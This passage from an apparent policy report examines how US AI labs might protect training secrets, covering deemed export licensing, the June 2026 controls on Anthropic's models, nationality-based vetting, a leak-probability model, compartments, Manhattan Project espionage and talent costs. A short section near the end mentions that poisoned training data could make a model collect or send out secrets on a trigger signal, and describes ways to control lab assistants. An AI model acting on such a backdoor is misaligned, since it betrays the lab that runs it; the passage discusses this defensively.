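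Researchers on work visas, students and tourists are all foreign persons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees.

For everyone else, BIS goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen would normally count as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. The separate regulations for weapons technology are stricter. They treat a release to someone as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

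A company needs a license to share technology with a foreign researcher only if it would need one to send the same technology to that researcher's country. A lab might therefore be free to explain something to a British researcher but need a license to explain it to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

### How officials judge an application

BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require the company to file a separate application for each person. The company must submit the person's passport, visa and work authorization, and a résumé that covers education, jobs, publications and military service and explains any gaps. It must also submit a letter that describes the technology and exactly what the person will do with it, because "for research purposes" is too vague.

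BIS's policy is to approve an application if the company accepts the license conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized users or uses. GAO explains that the departments of Defense, Energy and State also help review export licenses. An agency has 30 days to make a recommendation after receiving a referral, and disagreements go to an interagency committee, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

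Export licensing amounts to government vetting, and the agencies may know things about a researcher that no lab could find out. But the application consists mostly of documents that the company and the researcher supply. It also requires a precise job description, which suits AI research badly. Someone who moves from preparing data to designing models might need a new license, even though their loyalties haven't changed.

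Officials are taking longer to decide on export licenses. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds, approved 85% and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024 and 62 days for 2025, when it processed about 30,500. BIS notes that this is well under the law's 90-day benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. A July letter to the bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), blames the delays on the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. It also cites reports that officials are holding some applications indefinitely.

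The official average may understate the delays because it leaves out applications that BIS is still processing. Exporters who answered the CSIS survey reported much longer waits, although the sample leaned toward semiconductor companies. Only 30% of respondents to a survey in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines.

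BIS doesn't appear to publish a separate average processing time for deemed exports. A June amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require one. A lab with 200 foreign researchers who needed licenses would have to file 200 applications and, if the overall average applied, wait about two months for each decision. If a secret stays valuable for six months, a third of that time would pass during the wait.

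### Which AI know-how needs a license

The regulations don't cover published information, such as open journal papers or posts on public websites. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A company loses that exemption once it decides to keep a result proprietary. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished by definition, so neither exemption normally applies to them.

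Under these exemptions, if the government did control a training recipe, a lab might need a license to explain it to one Chinese employee but could generally post it online for everyone without one.

Whether a secret covered by the regulations needs a license depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which identifies sensitive items and the technology for making them. Companies can share unlisted technology with most foreign staff without a license, unless a restriction on a particular user or use applies. No entry on the list appears to cover methods for training general-purpose AI models.

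A lab that designs its own chips may hold listed technology, but BIS has been lenient with foreign staff even there. Since October 2022, American companies have been able to release certain technology for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*. A later rule, which covered quantum technology among other things, excluded some deemed exports to avoid disrupting research and allowed others under a general license with annual reports, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies* explains.

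The government came closest to a standing control on frontier AI models with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. The rule added entry 4E091, for model weights, to the list (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The entry covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excluded models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

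In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. BIS repealed most of it, including the entry for weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

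The repeal changed little for algorithmic secrets, because the entry had covered the finished model and not the methods used to build it. The controls BIS introduced the same day concern chips and data centers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the computing power that overseas data centers can supply to companies based in China and certain other countries. This restriction may protect secrets indirectly, because a company that obtains a training recipe still needs computers to use it.

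### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. But the letter required a license for any release to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

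Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export license. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other AI models.

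Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its foreign staff lost access to systems some of them had presumably helped build. Commerce then authorized release to specific trusted partners. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the license requirement altogether on June 30, including for deemed exports. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

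### Using a model and knowing its recipe

Letting someone use a model may well not count as releasing technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner run software on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't otherwise receive code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

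Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But engineers can also work backward from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code from the deemed export rule. A company sued over the Anthropic letter on June 23, but no court appears to have settled the question.

Explaining to a foreign researcher how Anthropic trained Mythos would much more clearly be a release than letting them use the model, because the regulations expressly count spoken exchanges of technology as releases. Deemed export law therefore fits training secrets better than the use of a model, yet Lutnick's letter imposed its license requirement on the two models.

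A foreign employee in sales could use Mythos every day and learn almost nothing about its training. A foreign engineer who had designed part of the training run lost access to the model on June 12 but still remembered the design. Commerce could perhaps send a letter that named a lab's training methods instead. The letter would have to describe the methods precisely enough for the lab to know which conversations needed a license, and officials might not know enough to do that.

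### Contacts, conduct and nationality

An application for a deemed export license must include a technology control plan, which sets out the employer's access rules. At an AI lab, the plan might limit a code repository and its chat channel to named people, set aside rooms for discussing the method, and require a briefing for everyone involved. These measures resemble RAND's compartments. Preventing disclosure in conversation is harder, because staff would need to know which colleagues lacked a license before answering a question.

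In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. The export regulations contain a precedent for this, although it applies to companies outside the United States. A foreign company that lawfully holds controlled technology can, under certain conditions, share it with a regular employee from a third country. One way to qualify is to have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

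Substantive contacts include traveling regularly to such a country, having business relationships or a home there, and receiving pay from it. Under the regulations, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". A British company could therefore clear a Chinese employee by screening them, while a Californian company would need a license to share the same information with that person. This supports Khawam and Schnabel's view that the government can manage the risk without treating everyone from one country alike.

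However, the list of contacts also includes "recent or continuing contact" with nationals of the embargoed country. Someone who phones their parents in Shanghai every week would seem to meet that description, and the company would then have to presume that they might pass the technology on. A lab that applied the test literally could exclude most Chinese nationals anyway. The test would work better if the lab asked who the contacts were and whether they had any connection to a government or competitor.

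Supporters of stricter limits on nationals of rival states can argue that the main danger is pressure, which may begin after a researcher has been vetted. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and Chinese officials can threaten a researcher's relatives. A passport is also much easier to verify than a person's account of their contacts, which Benjamin Bishop lied about on his clearance forms. Commerce's inspector general reviewed how BIS could better prevent unauthorized releases to China and drew attention to the exclusion that lets companies share advanced chip technology with Chinese staff.

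The strength of this argument depends on how much more likely such nationals are to leak than other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people know a lab's secrets, and 150 of them are Chinese nationals on visas. If 2% of those 150 would pass secrets to China, compared with 0.4% of everyone else, excluding them would remove three of about six leakers, along with 147 people who would not have leaked. If the rate among the visa holders were 8%, excluding them would remove 12 of about 15 leakers.

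Nobody appears to have measured the real rates, and they can't be inferred from prosecutions because investigators look harder at people with ties to China. A general ban would also exclude many of the field's best researchers, who come from abroad. A more defensible policy might treat nationality as a reason to look more closely, then decide on the evidence about the individual. Some researchers would still be impossible to clear, because neither they nor the government could show that their relatives were safe from pressure.

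### Three researchers and one recipe

Suppose a lab has a secret training recipe, and three of its researchers are a Chinese national on a work visa, a Chinese national with a green card and a US citizen. Today the lab could probably explain the recipe to all three without a license. The table covers the case where the Commerce Department has added the recipe to the control list and requires a license to export it to China.

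| Event | Chinese national on a work visa | Green-card holder | US citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab explains the recipe to them | License needed | No license | No license |
| They explain it to a US citizen at an American rival | No license | No license | No license |
| They explain it to a Chinese national on a visa at that rival | License needed | License needed | License needed |
| They explain it to someone in China | License needed | License needed | License needed |
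| They leave the lab | The lab reports the departure to BIS | No report | No report |

The lab needs a license to share the recipe with the visa holder but not with the green-card holder, who may have the same relatives in China and the same opportunities to leak. If the visa holder gets a green card, the lab no longer needs the license and BIS stops asking for reports, even though the person's ties haven't changed. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, also has a green card, so the rule would not have applied to what OpenAI told him. Chenguang Gong, who stole files on missile sensors, is a US citizen, so it would not have applied to what an employer told him either.

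A lab can't easily extend the restriction to green-card holders on its own. Federal law generally bars employers from rejecting most permanent residents for not being citizens, unless another law or a government contract requires it. The lab could still vet all three researchers the same way.

None of the three needs a license to take the recipe to an American competitor and explain it to citizens there. BIS doesn't treat a transfer between two people in the United States as an export unless the recipient is a foreign person. The first lab would have to rely on trade secret law, and it is difficult to prove what somebody said. A conversation at the competitor would be a deemed export only if someone without a green card or citizenship took part, and the competitor might not know that the information was controlled.

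The rule covers all three researchers if they contact someone in China. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the researcher intended to benefit a foreign government, the point on which Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed. This might deter a researcher who would otherwise think a phone call to a former classmate was harmless. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the researcher said and that the recipe was controlled.

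The license also does little once the visa holder knows the recipe. They must certify in writing that they won't pass it on without any authorization the regulations require, and the lab reports to BIS once a year on their job and immigration status. If they leave, the lab must report the departure and, if known, the reason and whether they have joined another organization in the United States or abroad. After that, the researcher still has a duty not to export the recipe, but BIS no longer requires the lab to report on them, even though the risk may have grown.

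A new control would come too late for foreign researchers who already knew the recipe, though the lab could stop telling them about improvements. A researcher who invented the recipe is an even harder problem, because the deemed export rule restricts what a company releases to a foreign person, and the inventor knew the idea before the company had anything to release. The government might have been able to refuse a license for controlled technology that the work depended on. But an inventor who started from published papers and their own experiments might learn the secret without any licensing officer ever having considered them.

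## How much does vetting help when many people share a secret?

A licensing officer or background investigator judges one person at a time. But a lab loses a secret if any one of the people who know it reveals it, so the number of people who know it matters as well as how trustworthy each of them is.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose n people know a secret, and each has the same chance p of deliberately leaking it in a given year. If their decisions don't affect one another, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

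Nobody has measured p for AI researchers. The table assumes 0.1%, or one person in a thousand each year, and assumes that vetting halves it by keeping out some likely leakers and deterring others. This probably overstates the effect of vetting, because screening is poor at picking out rare leakers. The last two columns add a 2% yearly chance, unaffected by vetting, that each person gives the secret away innocently, for example by answering a new colleague's question.

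| People who know the secret | Deliberate leak, no vetting | Deliberate leak, with vetting | Any leak, no vetting | Any leak, with vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 19% | 19% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 65% | 64% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 88% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

When 100 people share a secret, vetting reduces the chance of any leak by less than one percentage point. Even vetting that stopped every deliberate leak would leave the chance at about 87%. Cutting the list to ten people reduces it to 19% without any vetting.

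The model makes several assumptions that matter:

- Everyone is equally risky. If one person in the hundred had a 10% chance of leaking and the rest had none, the chance of a deliberate leak would be about the same, but a check that found that person would remove all of it. Vetting is worth more when a few people carry most of the risk and something in their records shows it.
- People leak independently. If a whole team picks up careless habits or moves to a rival together, leaks come in clusters. For the same p, that makes a year with no leaks more likely than the formula implies.
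- Every leak gives away the whole secret. Many innocent remarks convey only a rough idea, or reach someone with no use for it, so 88% overstates the chance of losing a complete recipe.
- The list doesn't grow. If 15 of the 100 people leave each year and the lab replaces them, 145 people will know the secret after three years.

The last two assumptions push in opposite directions, and there is no good evidence on which matters more.

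### Who receives the secret

Vetting looks much more useful when the lab is mainly worried about a foreign state whose companies can't hire the lab's researchers and whose engineers don't socialize with them. That state may depend on a deliberate leak. If 100 people share the secret, vetting would reduce the state's yearly chance of getting it from 9.5% to 4.9%.

Some innocent disclosures will still reach the state indirectly. If one in 20 did, they would add as much risk as deliberate leaking. The state's chance of getting the secret would then be 18% without vetting and 14% with it, so vetting would remove about a quarter of the risk instead of half.

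A domestic competitor, on the other hand, can learn the secret through almost any channel, and vetting hardly changes its chances of doing so. Once it has the secret, a foreign state can approach the competitor's staff, whom the first lab never vetted, and the original list of 100 no longer includes everyone who could leak it.

### Why vetting does more for weights

Without other controls, the same arithmetic would apply to weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that someone with unthrottled access could easily copy even a huge weights file. But a lab can prevent any one person from having such access. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data.

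A two-person rule makes vetting more effective because a thief needs an accomplice, and both have to get past the vetting. If each of 100 people has a 0.1% chance of turning bad in a given year, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.5%, compared with 9.5% for at least one. Halving each person's chance then cuts the risk to about 0.1%, roughly a quarter of what it was. Two would-be thieves would also have to find each other and risk approaching a loyal colleague.

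Limits on outgoing data also help protect weights. An insider whom vetting missed may need weeks to transfer them, which gives the lab time to notice. But a researcher who remembers a recipe can leak it without a second person's approval or a fast connection. The lab's main alternative to trusting that researcher is not to share the recipe with them, so reducing the number of people with access matters much more for secrets than for weights.

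Part of a lab's advantage may lie in its training data, which it can guard as it guards model weights. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Nobody can memorize a training dataset, though an engineer can remember how the lab filtered it. The experiment used far less computing power than a frontier model needs, so the relative gains from data and recipes may be different at the largest labs.

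### Compartments, level by level

A lab can shorten the list of people who know each secret by dividing its secrets into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest it might, for instance, separate new model designs from data processing, or current methods from plans for future research. In their framework, the barriers become stricter at each higher security level.

| Level | How the lab separates its secrets | What a thief could reach through one employee's account |
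|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no compartments | Every team's secrets |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | One team's material, plus anything other teams have shared with that person |
| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, an access list and its own nondisclosure agreement; software enforces the list and logs transfers | One compartment and some edited summaries; requests across several compartments may raise an alert |
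| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of files | One compartment, even if the thief controls all of its servers |
| 5 | Top compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | One compartment; reaching another takes a separate physical or human operation |

RAND's fictional Dr. Chen needs a summary for her work on training data. At level 4, two people would have to approve the summary, and her copy would carry a hidden mark. At level 5, she wouldn't know who works on the training recipe. Her request would go through administrators who don't know the technical content, and someone would bring her the answer on a controlled storage device with a second person present.

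For secrets that people remember, the useful parts of this system are the access list and, at level 5, Chen's inability to identify whom to ask. A planted employee would have the same difficulty.

In the leak model, compartments reduce how much each person can give away, but not how likely each person is to leak. If a lab divides a recipe among five groups of 20 and only five other people know all of it, the yearly chance that one of those five people reveals the whole recipe is about 10%, compared with 88% when 100 people know everything. An adversary could still assemble the recipe by recruiting someone from each group, but that is much harder than recruiting one person. Compartments don't help if the secret is a single sentence, because it can't be usefully divided.

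### Why research resists compartments

Researchers often can't say in advance which piece of another team's work they will need. A manager who decides what to share has to guess, and may miss a useful connection that nobody thought to look for.

OpenAI developed its o1 reasoning model under a system it called "tenting", in which staff could discuss a project only with others admitted to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, quotes one person complaining that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific things they needed. That probably made the work easier, but it also meant more people held each secret.

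The physicist Leo Szilard made the strongest complaint of this kind about the American atomic bomb program. He told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the program in recognizing that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Without them, he said, it could have had the material 18 months earlier. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes this testimony and records that the physicist Edward Condon left the Los Alamos laboratory after a month, saying the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Both men were determined critics, and Szilard's figure can't be tested because the project was never run without compartments. Szilard also said that important matters gradually leaked between compartments anyway, so compartments may slow a lab's work without keeping the list of people who know each secret short.

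### The Manhattan Project as a test

The Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, used both vetting and compartmentalization. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how the FBI checked each worker's background for crimes and suspicious connections. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and workers were supposed to learn only what their jobs required. The Army split up blueprints and orders for raw materials so that suppliers couldn't work out what it was building.

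At least four spies worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. Seborer's role became public only in 2019. Despite tapped phones and opened letters, project security caught none of the spies there, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015).

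Officials didn't know how badly they had failed. According to Aftergood (2014), *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, an internal history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. A lab that has found no leaks could easily make the same mistake.

Fuchs and Hall got past vetting in different ways. Fuchs was spying for the Soviet Union in Britain before he came to Los Alamos with a British delegation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had been a Communist student in Germany, which was a warning sign. But because the work was shared with Britain, the secret's safety also depended on British vetting. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, writes that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the project mainly from sources in the British program,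 while the Americans it first tried to recruit ignored or rejected its approaches.

Hall had little past to investigate. He graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he went to the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944, while already working on the bomb, and later gave a Soviet contact a report on the design. A better check before hiring might have stopped Fuchs, but it would probably have missed Hall. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done, but prosecutors never charged him because they lacked usable evidence.

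Officials also set aside some of the warnings that vetting produced. Investigators found that J. Robert Oppenheimer had Communist friends and relatives and had given money to Communist-backed causes. One thought he might still be connected with the Communist Party, and recommended giving him a stern warning and bodyguards who would also watch him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July 1943 because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves seems to have been right about Oppenheimer's loyalty. But an AI lab would also be tempted to clear the inventor of its best training method despite warnings, and it might misjudge that person's loyalty.

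The project's records offer a rough check on the leak model. Its security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or other leaks and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That ratio of about 15 to 1 is close to the model's 20 to 1. The case counts are of investigations, so they miss undiscovered leaks and include false suspicions. Many of the leaks did little damage. Several ministers in the South alarmed officials by preaching about the energy in uranium-235, but investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

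A deliberate leak rate of 0.1% is also plausible given the spying at Los Alamos. If, for illustration, 4,000 people had worked there for two years each, four spies would imply a yearly rate of 0.05%. The rate among people who understood the bomb was probably higher, because Fuchs and Hall belonged to a much smaller group of scientists. Oppenheimer had insisted on regular meetings where the top scientists could discuss each other's problems, so the spies who mattered most worked in the least compartmented part of the project.

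Those spies told the Soviets much more about the bomb's design than about how to produce the material for it, according to Wellerstein. That may be because compartments limited the damage, but the production plants were also too large and complicated for a few spies to describe.

Whether the Manhattan Project's secrecy succeeded depends on which country it was meant to keep out. Project leaders found no evidence of German or Japanese spying, and the bomb surprised Japan. Secrecy could at best delay a Soviet bomb. Wellerstein explains that generals like Groves saw this as its purpose, since secrecy could make a bomb slower and more expensive to build even if it couldn't prevent one.

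### How long must the secret last?

Bomb designs stay dangerous for decades, but most training recipes lose their value much sooner. One estimate of how long a recipe stays valuable is the time other improvements take to deliver the same saving in computing power. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, a recipe that cuts it by a factor of s is equivalent to log s / log g years of progress.

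Estimates of g vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use about three, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about six. *A Rosetta Stone* also compared individual models directly and found gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, but it calls that method quite unreliable.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match a recipe that halves computing needs | Time to match a recipe that cuts them tenfold |
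|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months |

A recipe can keep its value longer than this if only its owner can combine it with the newer methods. It can also lose its value sooner if someone else discovers it, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests. The best models with openly available weights are some months behind the strongest closed ones, though that gap reflects differences in computing power and data as well as secrets.

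Older industries kept their secrets for about as long. A 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and learned how a new one worked within about a year. Most of those firms had simpler products than a frontier model, but fewer of their employees talked with competitors online.

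Progress may now be faster than these estimates suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text after their initial training but before any further training. OpenAI's measure of prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

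That doesn't mean secrets now expire seven times sooner. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI may have applied two years of ordinary research all at once and then used computing power it had failed to exploit earlier. The measure also leaves out methods that labs apply after the initial training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

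A secret is easier to keep if it only matters for a short time. If 100 people know a recipe that matters for five months, the chance of a deliberate leak is about 4%, and vetting reduces it to 2%. The chance of any leak is still 59%, but it drops to 8% if only ten people know. If the recipe had to stay secret for five years, the chance of a deliberate leak among 100 people would be 39%, or 22% with vetting.

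In the same model, if the risk is spread evenly through the year, 100 people will keep a secret for an average of 172 days before someone reveals it, deliberately or not. Vetting extends that to about 176 days. Reducing the list to ten people extends it to nearly five years, long after most recipes would have lost their value. Four extra days might matter more as progress speeds up, because a rival that stays a week behind misses more improvement than it used to, but they are still a small gain for the work of vetting 100 people.

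The short shelf life of secrets also affects when a lab should check people. Under the SL5 Task Force's screening schedule, a secret that stays valuable for five months could be discovered and lose its value between two checks of the same person.

The best argument for vetting in a fast-moving field is that it can remove a spy who would otherwise stay at the lab and pass on each new method as it appears. Removing such a person protects secrets that the lab hasn't discovered yet, whereas a researcher who leaves for a rival takes knowledge that soon goes out of date. Fuchs kept supplying information until shortly before his arrest in 1950, and Hall passed the Soviets material about the hydrogen bomb after he had left Los Alamos. The leak model covers one secret at a time, so it leaves out this benefit, which could be large if a foreign state has someone inside.

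### AI systems that know the secrets

Labs now also give their secrets to AI systems that write code and help with research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to a lab's code could reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. An employee seeking those secrets might be able to ask the assistant instead of recruiting a colleague. An attacker could also plant training data that makes a model collect or send out secrets when it receives a particular signal.

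Background checks on finances and foreign relatives don't apply to an AI system, but a lab can control it in other ways. The lab can give the assistant only the files that the person asking is allowed to see, log every answer, and delete the assistant's working notes when a task ends. Control is harder if the lab has trained the model on its secret methods, because anyone who can question the model might be able to extract them. The RAND framework limits the use of secrets as training data starting at level 2, and at level 4 it bans coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

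AI could also reduce the number of people who know a secret. If software does work that once took 100 engineers, perhaps only ten people need to understand the recipe. In the leak model, that would protect the recipe far better than vetting all 100. The lab would need to prevent its remaining staff from browsing all the information the software holds, or each of them could learn every secret.

At the same time, AI makes it easier for rivals to find a secret without a leak. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, supports the claim in its title with evidence from public models, many of which competitors can also use. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labor has already made AI research about twice as fast, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments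 could still slow progress later.

If a rival had a 50% chance of discovering a method on its own within a year, doubling its pace of research would raise that chance to 75%. Vetting researchers or sharing the method with fewer of them would not reduce the risk of independent discovery. A lab could do more to reduce it by protecting the weights of its best research model, since a rival that stole them could use the model to look for the lab's other secrets.

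## What would vetting cost in talent, speed and openness?

Vetting 100 researchers might keep a training recipe secret for only a few extra days, and a lab has to weigh that against the harm the checks could do. They could drive away people the lab needs, delay new hires, and make staff less willing to talk to outsiders about safety.

### How many researchers came from abroad

Most leading AI researchers in the United States seem to have come from abroad, although the available figures cover different groups. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That category would include an American citizen who studied at Oxford.

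*Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the Paulson Institute's former think tank MacroPolo, covered researchers with papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In 2019 the shares were 27% and 31%.

Khawam and Schnabel describe the 38% as a share of all researchers at leading conferences in 2024, up from 29% five years earlier. They seem to have combined two different measures, because 29% was the China-educated share of top researchers worldwide in 2019, and that share was 47% in 2022. They also write that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. MacroPolo's figures imply about a third. US institutions employed 42% of the top researchers in 2022, and 38% of those had studied in China, so this group made up 16% of all top researchers,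 out of the 47% who had studied in China.

None of this shows how many people at frontier labs are foreign citizens, and a researcher with a degree from Beijing may have been a US citizen for years. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens. She also said only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

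### Citizens only, or citizenship sooner?

After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, some technology leaders called for a focus on hiring US citizens. They included Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire, who wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Washington Post reporting quoted by Slashdot.

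Mulligan had argued for nearly the opposite six months earlier. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. In the Post's *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) pointed out that President Trump had just given national medals to six technology leaders, five of them immigrants.

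Faster citizenship would let more researchers apply for security clearances, which only citizens can hold. Permanent residents normally wait five years to apply for citizenship. But becoming a citizen doesn't change anyone's relatives or business interests. Alfozan had a green card and had lived in the country for more than a decade when he joined OpenAI, so a faster pathway might have made him a citizen by then.

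A citizens-only rule would have kept Alfozan out of OpenAI, along with a large part of the field. Criteria based on conduct would have led to a narrower question about conflicts of interest. Dwoskin and colleagues report that he had worked as a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that aimed to expand the technology industry in the Middle East. That was a good reason to ask, though many loyal engineers have similar side jobs.

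The argument worried people who had done nothing wrong. Two OpenAI employees told the Post that colleagues were having tense conversations about what the arrest meant for immigrant workers. One said staff were discussing on Slack whether the government would now press the company not to hire foreign nationals.

### Does suspicion drive researchers away?

The best evidence comes from universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose ties to China. One was Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. Prosecutors learned that he probably had no duty to disclose those ties and dropped his case a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

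Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) reports that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Affiliations on published papers also showed a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China.

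Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many people who think about leaving never go. China was also spending heavily on research, which could have attracted people regardless of the prosecutions. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, separates these causes better by using career records to compare ethnically Chinese students with others over time. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Prospective students and graduates both became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, so China's own attractions can't explain the whole change.

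Established AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 were still at one. They had stayed through most of the China Initiative and a pandemic. A lab's own vetting would also be less frightening than a federal prosecution, and frontier labs pay far more than universities. The larger loss may be younger people who never come, and they would not appear in a lab's resignation figures.

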